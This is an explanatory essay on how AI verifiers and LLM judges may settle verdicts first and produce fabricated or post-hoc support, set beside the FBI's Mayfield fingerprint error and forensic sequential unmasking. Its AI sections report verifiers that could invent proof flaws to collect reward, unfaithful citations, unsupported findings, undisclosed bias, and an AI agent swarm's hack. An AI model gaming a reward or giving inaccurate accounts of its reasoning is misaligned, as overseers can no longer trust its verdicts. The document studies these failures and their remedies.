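# Conclusion-first reasoning and fabricated support in AI verification

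## What it means to decide first and find support afterwards

An AI verifier is a language model that decides whether something is correct. People use verifiers to check whether sources support a claim, whether code works, and whether a cited source contains what a writer attributes to it, and to inspect the work of other models. A checker, which can be an AI verifier or a human examiner, gives a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". It usually also gives support for the verdict, in the form of quotations, facts, features of an object, or steps of an argument.

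In conclusion-first reasoning, the checker reaches a verdict and then produces reasons that fit it. Readers tend to assume that the verdict followed from the reasons, but such reasons are a post-hoc rationalisation, whether they are true or false. Support is fabricated when it does not exist in the material examined, as with an invented quotation or a ridge that is not on the fingerprint.

Much of the research concerns the LLM judge, a large language model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of a person or another model. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), these judges evaluate models' answers, data and its labels, autonomous agents' actions, and chains of reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one system to pick the best of several attempts at a task, track an agent's progress, and supply the reward that trains another model. When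 a verdict is used as a reward, a bad one also affects what the other model learns.

Verifiers have quickly become good at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on policy evaluation papers and found that the share of errors detected rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months, though the 99% is for papers with a single error. This measure, called recall, doesn't count errors that a verifier makes up. Some jobs are also now too big for people to do without AI help. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so the investigators used other models to help read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team was left wondering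 whether the models' reports were true.

### How a language model writes a verdict

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. The verdict is also one or more tokens. A standard LLM judge asked for a score gives the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues instead average up to 20 possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, because the usual method gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on a set of command-line tasks.

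If a model writes "refuted" before giving its reasons, it generates those reasons from a text in which the verdict is already settled. Writing the reasons first means the model can use them to reach the verdict, which is part of the appeal of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The model planned to end the second line with "rabbit" before it began writing that line. When the researchers suppressed the concept, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A model can presumably plan towards a verdict in the same way. In the same work, when Claude was given a hint about the answer to a hard maths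 problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

### Three questions and one example

Complaints that a model "made up its reasons" run together three questions:

1. Was the verdict settled before the model wrote its reasons?
2. Did the stated reasons influence the verdict?
3. Is the cited evidence real?

To find out whether a model settled on its verdict early, a researcher can ask for the verdict before any reasoning or try to read it from the model's internal activity. Finding out whether the stated reasons influenced the verdict requires a separate test, in which the researcher changes the reasons and checks whether the verdict changes. Checking whether a quotation is real is easy, since anyone with the source can look for it.

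An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the source text reads: "In 1974 the city closed the Harrow Street bridge to lorries, after inspectors found rust in two cables. Cars kept using the bridge during the repairs. In 1979 it reopened to all traffic." The claim to check is that no cars crossed the bridge between 1974 and 1979. The right verdict is "refuted". Below are four outputs, each with a stipulated account of the hidden process that produced it.

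| Output | What the checker writes | Verdict settled first? | Reasons influenced it? | Evidence real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | "Cars kept using the bridge during the repairs." The claim is refuted. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early verdict, real quotation | Exactly the same words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misread quotation | "In 1979 it reopened to all traffic." So nothing crossed before then, and the claim is supported. | Yes | No | The words are real, but they do not mean that |
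| Invented quotation | "The ban applied only to vehicles above three tonnes." Cars could cross, and the claim is refuted. | Yes | No | No |

The checker with the early verdict might have leaned towards "refuted" as soon as it read the word "lorries", then looked for a sentence to support that verdict. The checker that misread its quotation might have seen a note saying that the claim came from a distinguished local historian. Such a note is a cue: information that should not affect a verdict but may.

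Sound reasoning and deciding first produce identical text, so readers cannot tell them apart. A program that only searches the source for the quoted words would accept the misread quotation. It would reject the invented one, but any test that scores only verdicts would accept that too, because the verdict is right.

Fabricated support is not, by itself, evidence that the verdict came first, because fabrication has other causes. A checker that had not yet reached a verdict could misquote the source, writing down a sentence that is not in it, and then base its verdict on that sentence.

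Deciding first is not always a fault. A mathematician may be sure of a theorem for years before finding the proof, and the proof is no worse for it. People's accounts of their own decisions are sometimes post hoc too, an objection that *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) responds to. If the support is complete and the reader can check it, it hardly matters that the conclusion came first. But a verifier that looks for support for a fixed verdict may leave out evidence against it, and readers mostly use verifiers to avoid doing the checking themselves.

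### The answers come apart in real systems

A model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it when given a bad argument. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models questions with two possible answers and then altered the models' reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, which suggests that the answers seldom depended on the reasoning. When they instead substituted mistaken reasoning that pointed to the other answer, answers changed more often. On one task, spotting anachronisms, more than half of the answers changed in every model. The models were not trained to reason at length, so the percentages may not apply to models that are.

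Stated reasons can also be accurate but omit something that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, deciding on loan applications, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 inputs, without citing religion as a reason. No one could have detected this difference in approval rates from a single approval letter.

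The clearest case of a verifier being rewarded for its verdict regardless of its evidence comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Apart from a check on format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s the score from human experts. Because the formula did not include the listed flaws, a verifier could invent an error in a proof that the experts had scored 0, give it a 0 and receive the full reward. The team therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so measuring score accuracy alone would have missed the improvement.

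A correct finding may also lack support in the material supplied. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models reconstruct what AI agents had done in a simulated bank. An agent might cite its source as "in-3", but the researchers withheld the table showing which record that was, so the justified answer was that the evidence did not identify the record. Anthropic's Sonnet named a record anyway in 26 of 28 such cases, and 22 of those 26 answers were correct when checked against the full log. An investigator with only the supplied material could not have told those 22 from the other four.

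Citations raise the same problem in everyday use. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. To test for a causal effect, they copied a few words from an answer by Command R+, a 2024 model, into a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases.

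That figure is now mainly of historical interest. It came from one model and counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, scored every answer, and added a control run with nothing planted. The citation moved to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The test directly detects citations that follow matching words. It is reasonable to infer that the model had its answer before it consulted the passages, but the test does not establish this.

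### Reasons first or verdict first

A little probability makes the issue of order precise. Let X be the material the checker receives (here the source and the claim), E its explanation and V its verdict. The chance of getting a particular explanation together with a particular verdict splits up in two ways:

P(E, V | X) = P(E | X) · P(V | X, E) = P(V | X) · P(E | X, V)

When a model writes its reasons first, it samples an explanation based on the material, then a verdict based on both the material and the explanation. When it writes its verdict first, it samples the verdict from the material alone, then an explanation that takes the verdict as given.

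Labelling before explaining and explaining before labelling are both older than today's chatbots. *e-SNLI* (2018) first trained a network to choose a label and then explain it, and later tried the reverse order, which it described as more natural. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) describes explanations conditioned on the label as post hoc, though it recommends predicting first in its subtitle.

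Some current AI judges are designed to give the verdict before the explanation. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on the security of mobile networks, has its judge write four scores and then a short rationale, so that the rationale cannot influence the scores. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a judge agreed better with human annotators when it scored before explaining. Dropping the explanation also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. A verdict that comes first may well be more accurate, but an explanation written afterwards cannot have produced that verdict.

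The two products in the equation are equal, so a perfectly consistent model would give the same pairs of explanation and verdict, in the same proportions, whichever came first. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this consistency. In practice, a model can sample from a different distribution when asked for reasons first than when asked for the verdict first, so the order can change the verdicts.

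Even when a model writes its explanation before its verdict, its internal state may already favour a verdict, because it has processed all of X before it writes the first word of E. P(E | X) then gives most of its weight to explanations that lead to that verdict. On the Harrow Street bridge, a checker that already favours "supported" is more likely to quote the sentence about reopening and leave out the one about cars. The verdict then follows from the explanation, and P(V | X, E) looks sound, because the bias affected the choice of explanation instead. The explanation may even have no effect on the verdict, if P(V | X, E) equals P(V | X) for every explanation the model might write.

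Researchers have to measure how often models commit to an answer before their written reasoning ends. The visible reply is a poor guide, because many models now write a long chain of thought before it. A reply that opens with "refuted" may follow pages of reasoning that the reader never sees.

### What the checker sees, and when

Output order is the order in which the model writes the parts of its answer, while information order is about what the checker sees first and what someone withholds until later. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) vary both in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, where judges compare two summaries of a document. The researchers vary the information by showing the judges either no labels or labels saying what kind of system wrote each summary. The labels may be true, swapped, or swapped and then corrected. Separately, they vary output order by comparing a judge that gives its verdict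 and then explains it with one that must first write notes quoting the texts. To enforce this order, an evidence lock then forbids changes to the notes, and the judge must score and rank from them alone.

Having a judge write its notes before its verdict is not enough if it can see the label, because it can still pick evidence to suit that label. Withholding the label is not enough either, since the judge can still jump to a verdict on some other ground and explain it afterwards. For a language model, withholding the label means leaving it out of the prompt and adding it in a later step, because an instruction to disregard the label leaves it in the text from which the model computes every later token.

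Forensic science is a useful comparison because it has documented this failure in trained people and developed a remedy. A notable example of the failure is the FBI's mistaken match of a fingerprint to the Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield in 2004. The remedy, linear sequential unmasking, requires examiners to record their analysis of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. The comparison may not hold for language models, because they usually receive the claim and the evidence together. A model can also invent a quotation through an error in generating text, and controlling what it sees, or when, would not necessarily prevent that.

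## How fingerprint examiners came to see features that were not there

The fingerprint that led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield came from a blue plastic bag. Spanish police found the bag, with detonators inside, in a stolen van near a railway station on 11 March 2004, the day bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people. They sent images of this print and others to the FBI through Interpol. Examiners call this kind of print a latent print, meaning an accidental impression, often partial or smudged, from an unknown finger. They compare latent prints with known prints, which officials take under controlled conditions.

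According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a 2006 report on the error, an FBI supervisor named Terry Green marked features of the latent print so that a computer could search for similar prints. The FBI's databases held prints from more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, and Green concluded that the fourth on the list had left the print. He looked up the name only after reaching that conclusion. It was Mayfield, who was on file because of an arrest in 1985, when he was a teenager. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match on 19 March. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, reviewed their results and agreed.

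On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. In May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, and a court-appointed fingerprint expert also declared a match. About two weeks after the arrest, the Spanish police identified the print as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification, and Mayfield went free after 14 days in custody.

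### Ten shared features and five that did not exist

Examiners rely heavily on minutiae, the places where a ridge ends, splits in two or forms a dot. On 22 March Green charted 15 minutiae that he believed the latent print shared with Mayfield's left index finger. Nobody can usually check such a list after a mistaken identification, because the true source never turns up. In this case the investigators had Daoud's prints, and in the chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* they compared each of the 15 with the finger that had actually touched the bag.

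Ten of the 15 were real. Daoud's finger had a ridge detail at each of those places, and Mayfield's happened to have one in a similar position, with the same number of ridges between the details. This is extremely unusual, since published examples of lookalike prints had shared at most eight or nine minutiae, even when someone had cropped the prints to hide the differences. It is less surprising after a database search, because a computer that looks through millions of people for the closest match will also find the closest wrong match. One examiner who had spent 14 years on a certification board told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications there, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

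Daoud's finger had no ending, split or dot at the locations of the other five. All five spots were blurred or ambiguous in the latent print. The office's consultants saw little or no reason to mark a feature at any of them without Mayfield's print as a guide. None of the five was among the seven features Green had encoded for the computer before he saw Mayfield's print.

Green's reading of those seven changed as well. After the comparison he reread three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. All five changes brought the latent print closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's finger later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of them. (The report's text gives seven encoded features, though its table of the charted minutiae marks only six as encoded.)

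Green and Wieners also relied on much finer details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. None of the details they cited matched anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a rolled print from Mayfield's military service, but not in a flat print from the same day or in the prints from 1985.

The examiners also had to explain away many differences between the prints. Nobody could match the upper left of the latent print to Mayfield's, so they attributed it to a second touch of the bag, though the only sign of one was a gap in the print. Elsewhere, two minutiae lay 1.52 mm apart in the latent print and 1.09 mm apart in Mayfield's. Green attributed some of these differences to the finger slipping or twisting, but of two distances running in nearly the same direction, one was too long and the other too short. The office thought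 each explanation was plausible on its own, but together they required too many coincidences.

### Circular reasoning

The office attributed the five features to circular reasoning. An examiner sees a clear feature in the known print, looks at the same spot in the murky latent print, makes out something like it, and counts it as a point of agreement. But the known print suggested the feature, so seeing it in the latent print is not independent evidence of a match.

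The error did not begin with a groundless verdict. As the Inspector General's office reconstructed it, ten real similarities made Mayfield a serious candidate, and only then did Green begin to see features that were not there. His tally rose from 10 to 15 while the evidence stayed the same. The number mattered, because at the time any FBI identification on fewer than 12 minutiae needed a supervisor's written approval. (The office doubted that this extra review would have helped, since Wieners would probably have done it.)

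Green's working habits made the drift easier. He told the investigators that when he compares prints, he ignores his earlier encoding and looks at the latent print afresh, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. FBI rules did not require him to record what he saw before the comparison, and without such a record an examiner can lose track of which features they saw first.

The three examiners explained themselves in statements dated 27 May 2004. They all said that the print had been of no value for identification, yet the laboratory went on to identify it as Daoud's. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* criticised these statements as uninformative and in places misleading. It found no intentional misconduct in the original match, so people can fabricate support without lying.

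### What the verifiers knew

FBI verifiers routinely knew the first examiner's conclusion, and Massey knew that Green had already declared a match. An international panel of seven fingerprint experts, which the FBI convened in June 2004, concluded that this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General's office found too little evidence to say that the procedure had biased Massey. He had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning, and other witnesses said that he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding and would not have let a colleague's conclusion sway him. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two examiners had biased his own review, but that review was informal and was not the official verification.

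The office also gave weight to the mistake of Kenneth Moses, the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please. His error suggests that an examiner could make the mistake without workplace pressure. But Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion. He recalled that once he had found eight matching minutiae, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error therefore does not show whether knowing that conclusion contributed to the mistake.

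Refusals to verify were very rare. Wieners had not had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the check may have caught very little.

The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but by the time the Spanish police objected, they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that if the person identified had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising, the laboratory might have revisited the match more sceptically. The office judged that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners.

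### What the Inspector General recommended

The written standards for the examination were 11 pages long and did not address circular reasoning, so the examiners had broken no specific rule. The Inspector General's office made 18 recommendations, one of which was that examiners should, where feasible, record the position and type of the features they see in a latent print before comparing it with a known one. Features found only afterwards should then carry less weight. The same idea underlies linear sequential unmasking.

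The office allowed an exception that would have covered the Mayfield case. Because many database searches end without an identification, full notes on every latent print would waste effort. An examiner could instead glance through the candidates, set aside a promising one, and only then document the latent print. But by then the examiner has seen the candidate print, which might suggest features that are not in the latent.

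The FBI's review teams had proposed one blind check per laboratory report, in which the verifier would not know the first examiner's conclusion and would also receive decoy prints. Up to 10% of these checks would contain no previously matched pair. The office objected that verifiers could tell which check was blind and take less care with the rest. It preferred to mix non-matching pairs in among all verifications. It also suggested a second independent verification when an identification rests on a single latent print from a database search. It warned against treating a verifier's refusal to confirm a match as a conflict to resolve, because colleagues might persuade the verifier to agree.

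The FBI adopted much of this. By the time of the office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print. If they later used a feature they had not marked, they had to record it on a second photograph. In ordinary verification, the verifier still received the first examiner's documentation and so knew the conclusion. The FBI reserved blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those that depend on a single print.

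### How often examiners revise what they saw

The Mayfield report could not show whether Green's revisions were unusual. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) tested this with 170 practising examiners in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*. Each examiner received 22 pairs of prints without being told that the two prints came from the same finger in 17 pairs and from different fingers in 5. Examiners first saw the latent print alone and marked its minutiae. The software then showed the known print beside it and logged every change to the markings.

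Examiners had added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the comparisons where they declared an identification. All 170 examiners revised at least some of their markings. In the study's one false identification, the examiner first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 more. This examiner rated the comparison easy. Of the ten other examiners who received the same pair, eight ruled out a match and two reached no conclusion.

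Of the 1,696 identifications, 1,695 were correct, so 90.3% should not be read as a rate of circular reasoning. The locations of the new minutiae are a better clue to such reasoning. The table gives the number of minutiae examiners added after seeing the known print, as a percentage of those they had marked before.

| Examiner's verdict | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
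|---|---|---|
| Identification | 21.1% | 76.5% (one case) |
| Inconclusive | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Exclusion | 8.5% | 4.6% |

Examiners added more features when the prints came from the same finger, even if they did not declare a match. This would be expected if a clear print helps people notice real features in a blurred one, much as a transcript helps a listener make out the words on a bad recording. Examiners also came to agree more. Among identifications, the share of minutiae in clear areas that every examiner marked rose from 17% to 23%. This is weaker evidence that the added features were real, because the examiners all looked at the same known print and it could have led them to the same mistakes.

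Some changes have more ordinary causes. Some laboratories at first mark only enough features to justify a comparison, and makers of search software discourage marking in some areas. An examiner may also be sure that a ridge ends but not exactly where, and decide on the position later.

Other findings are harder to excuse. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the markings and thought most of the changes reasonable, but occasionally found features that nobody could have detected without the known print. Late additions also mattered most where the evidence was thin. In 93 of the 140 identifications based on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, examiners had added at least one of those minutiae after seeing the known print. Ulery and colleagues also cite an older account of British examiners, who then needed 16 matching points to declare an identification. They would reach an "inner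 conviction" and then use the known print to "tease the points out" of the latent one.

However, heavy revision does not reliably indicate error. Some examiners revised heavily and were still right. The examiner who made the false identification kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, so this examiner revised heavily in general, not only in the case that went wrong. One false identification is also too few to estimate how well revision predicts error.

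Examiners in the study sometimes judged a latent print good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. When they then saw a known print from the same finger, they declared an identification in 26% of cases. The figure was 1.8% in an earlier study by the same group, which, unlike this one, did not require examiners to mark features. On the pairs of prints that both studies used, it was 24% in this study and 3% in the earlier one. The team suggests that marking correspondences in detail may have made identification seem more attainable. These identifications were correct, so the marking may have helped, but the same effort might also lead examiners to build a case for a similar print from a different finger.

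### What happens when researchers plant misleading information

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) recounts an early demonstration by Dror and Charlton (2006). To test whether irrelevant information changes a judgement, they gave fingerprint examiners the same prints the examiners had judged before, but led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

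That figure shows that trained examiners can be inconsistent in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in casework. Examiners also contradict themselves when the context stays the same. In earlier work by Ulery's group, examiners reversed 45% of their "good only for exclusion" ratings when they saw the same prints again several months later. Any estimate of the effect of context therefore needs to be compared with how often examiners change their decisions when the context is unchanged.

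Several experiments come closer to a verifier's position, because the misleading information is someone else's answer:

- Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the candidate lists from fingerprint databases. Examiners spent longer on whichever print chance had put at the top, and more often called it a match, whether or not it was.
- In another experiment, examiners who heard that an earlier match was erroneous tended to abandon their own previous finding of a match. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, describe this result.
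- Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces with made-up answers from a face-recognition algorithm. The answers influenced their judgements even though the researchers had told them to disregard the information. Howard and colleagues found a similar effect with made-up answers from another person.

The effect also occurs in other forensic disciplines. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which Curley and colleagues quote, counts 29 studies in 14 disciplines that show an influence of confirmation bias. The count doesn't measure the size of the effect, which tends to be stronger where the evidence is ambiguous, so a figure from difficult prints will not apply to easy ones.

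Stewart and Kukucka ran their own experiment with 149 members of the public. Participants compared a surveillance image of a criminal with three candidates whom a face-recognition program had supposedly found. All three were presumably innocent. In one task, each face came with a randomly assigned detail: a record of similar crimes, military service, or imprisonment at the time of the crime. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% picked the man with the criminal record. The other two men got 22.6% and 26.2% of the picks. So even being in prison at the time of the crime gave a man no protection from being picked, perhaps because inattentive participants noticed only the word "incarcerated".

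In the other task, each candidate was randomly assigned a "confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the criminal, rating it 4.21 out of 7 on average, against 3.20 for the face with the lowest. But the scores did not change whom they picked, with the three faces receiving 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of the choices. A cue can apparently change how evidence looks to people without changing their decision.

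The contrast between the two tasks is hard to interpret because one used only Black faces and the other only White faces, so the difference may come from the faces rather than the kind of cue. Only 21 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. None of the participants was a professional, but expertise may not help much. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compares forensic experts with novices, and in it biasing information affected experienced crime-scene investigators as much as undergraduates.

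### Can context make a checker more accurate?

Some researchers defend the use of context because it often suggests the correct answer. Curley and colleagues found a case where it did. They showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, then a face, and asked whether it was the same person. Before some of the faces, participants read a statement that the face matched or did not match. When the face did belong to the person in the video, participants who were told it matched answered more accurately, more confidently and faster. People who were better at recognising faces were no less influenced. Other work has found that pairs of people match faces better than individuals, partly because the weaker partner adopts the stronger one's answer.

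Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner who uses irrelevant information may reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. A court treats a fingerprint match as evidence from the fingerprint. If the examiner relied on a confession and the jury also hears it, the jury counts the confession twice. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment cannot show whether context improves accuracy overall, because the real criminal was never among the candidates.

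As an invented example, suppose a first examiner declares 10,000 matches, of which 200 are wrong. A blind verifier is right 95% of the time, on true and false matches alike. She wrongly disputes 490 true matches and lets through 10 errors, so she is right 9,500 times. A second verifier knows the first verdict and trusts it. He confirms 99% of the true matches and 80% of the false ones, so he wrongly disputes only 98 true matches. He is right 9,742 times, more often than the blind verifier, but he lets through 160 errors.

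By the usual measure, then, the trusting verifier is the more accurate one, and he passes 16 times as many false matches. The value of a verifier's agreement depends on a ratio:

P(agrees | the match is true) / P(agrees | the match is false)

This ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, for the blind verifier and 0.99/0.80, or about 1.2, for the trusting one. At a ratio of 1, a second opinion adds nothing to the first. Somebody has to sort out the 490 needless disputes that blind verification creates, so a laboratory might reasonably keep it for cases where a false match would do the most harm. But a verifier is there to catch wrong verdicts, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that because most first verdicts are right and a verifier can be accurate just by agreeing with them.

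A confession still has value, but it should go to whoever weighs all the evidence in the case, and that person needs to know that the fingerprint examiner has not already used it.

### What a case and an experiment can each establish

The Mayfield report established that a trained examiner, doing real work, had charted features that did not exist. This was possible because investigators could compare the charted features with the print of Daoud, the true source, and because Green's encoding for the computer happened to record some of what he saw before he looked at Mayfield's print. The report doesn't show how common such errors are, since the investigators studied this case because it had gone wrong. They also had to rely on the memories of people who by then knew about the mistake. They could not rerun the examination with better notes to see whether those would have prevented the error,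 and ten real similarities might have been enough to mislead even a careful examiner who had written everything down in advance.

Stewart and Kukucka assigned the criminal record at random, so nothing about the faces can explain why the man who had it received half the choices. But their participants rated and picked faces without listing the features they relied on, so the results cannot show whether anyone saw a likeness that was not there. Ulery and colleagues did record the features that real examiners marked, but did not give them a false conclusion. A laboratory study closer to the Mayfield case would give examiners a wrong answer, record the features they cite, and check each one against a clear print of the finger that left the mark.

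## Linear sequential unmasking and the experiments that tested it

After the Mayfield error, the FBI began requiring examiners to document a latent print before looking at any known print. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed a similar rule for DNA analysis in *Sequential Unmasking*. They wanted analysts to interpret the DNA from a crime scene, and write the interpretation down in full, before learning any suspect's DNA profile.

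DNA analysis leaves more room for judgement than its reputation suggests, especially when a sample is old, tiny or a mixture from several people. At each location a laboratory tests, a person has two genetic variants, or alleles, which are identified by numbers. Suppose a sample gives clear signals for alleles 12 and 14 and a faint one for 17. An analyst who knows the suspect has 14 and 17 may accept the faint signal as real. If the suspect had 14 and 16, the same analyst might dismiss the 17 as noise and assume the test had missed a 16. Tests do miss alleles, so neither reading is absurd.

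This flexibility also makes the statistics misleading. Suppose 2% of people fit the first reading and a different 5% fit the second. An analyst who would accept either reading if it fit the suspect would implicate 7% of innocent people, but might tell the court that only 2% of people fit.

To prevent this, Krane and colleagues divided the work between a case manager, who knows about the case, and an analyst, who does not. The analysis then has four steps:

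1. The analyst lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it and how likely the test was to miss an allele, and records which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. If the sample ought to contain a particular person's DNA, such as the victim's, the analyst sees that person's profile next and records what it leaves unexplained.
3. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit the unexplained part are in the population.
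4. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check them against the record.

The 2008 letter had no explicit rule about changing the record after step 4. In a 2015 letter, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and six colleagues, four of whom had signed the earlier letter, added such a rule and called the result linear sequential unmasking, or LSU. Examiners first analyse the trace evidence, such as a latent print, without the reference material, such as the suspect's print. They may revise that analysis later, subject to "a balanced restriction on the changes" (quoted in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*).

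The restriction on revising a judgement depends on the confidence the examiner recorded with it. A tentative judgement can reasonably be revised later. Revising a confident one needs extra scrutiny, such as a blind review by a second examiner, and a strict laboratory could forbid it altogether. Some freedom to revise makes sense, since a feature added late can be real. But the rule works only if the confidence ratings are sound, because an examiner who rated every judgement as tentative could later change any of them.

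LSU suits work that compares two things, such as a pair of fingerprints. A pathologist often has nothing to compare. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka therefore published an expanded version, LSU-E, for all forensic decisions. It ranks information by three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how far different people would take the information to mean the same thing.
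- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task.

Under this method, examiners start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist, who begins with the body. Dror and Kukucka also hoped to reduce inconsistency. In one study, fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time.

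### The Mayfield print on a worksheet

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the three criteria into a worksheet. The user writes down a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and notes how to limit any harm it might do. The worksheet replaces objectivity and relevance with subjectivity and irrelevance so that a low rating is always good.

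Their worked example is the Mayfield case. The ratings below are the ones they suggest for each general type of information.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent print | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document it first |
| The database's ranked list of candidates | 4 | 4 | 3 | Shuffle the list and hold back the ranks |
| The suspect's known print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show it after the latent print is on record |
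| The first examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Keep it from the verifier |
| The suspect's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Leave it out |

Under this plan, Terry Green would have marked every feature he could see in the latent print, and recorded his confidence in each, before anyone searched the database. A colleague would have run the search and given him the 20 candidates in random order. He would have compared them with the latent print and reached a conclusion before seeing the computer's ranks and scores. If these changed his mind, he would have had to record and justify the change. The verifier would have received the prints without Green's conclusion. The five features that did not exist would at least have been recorded as late additions.

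Laboratories can also set a cut-off and withhold any information rated above it from the examiner. Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify the number, and the table shows why choosing one is hard. A cut-off of 3 for biasing power would stop the examiner from seeing the suspect's print. A cut-off for irrelevance works better, but someone must decide what is relevant. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, counts information as relevant if a competent analyst using an accepted method needs it to draw conclusions from the physical evidence, according to a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics.

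That definition is easy to apply to fingerprints but much harder to apply to a death. The pathologist who performed George Floyd's autopsy chose not to watch the video of Floyd's arrest first, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (*Letter to the Editor*, 2021) object that the investigation of a sudden death in custody should start with the circumstances. To find out which facts are biasing, they suggest imagining the same events with different people, such as a large man kneeling on the neck of a slight, handcuffed woman until she stops moving. If the verdict would change, the identities were influencing it. This test can detect prejudice about who was involved, but it can't show whether a fact like a confession is biasing, because a confession has no counterpart to swap in.

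### Four measures that do different things

LSU-E combines four measures. Withholding a fact prevents it from influencing any part of the examination. Ordering the information so that the fact comes later protects only the steps before it, and the examiner still knows the fact when reaching a verdict. Recording the first analysis doesn't prevent influence by itself, but it lets a reader see what changed. Restricting changes to that analysis protects the record but may not protect the verdict, since an examiner can keep every recorded feature and still give some of them more weight.

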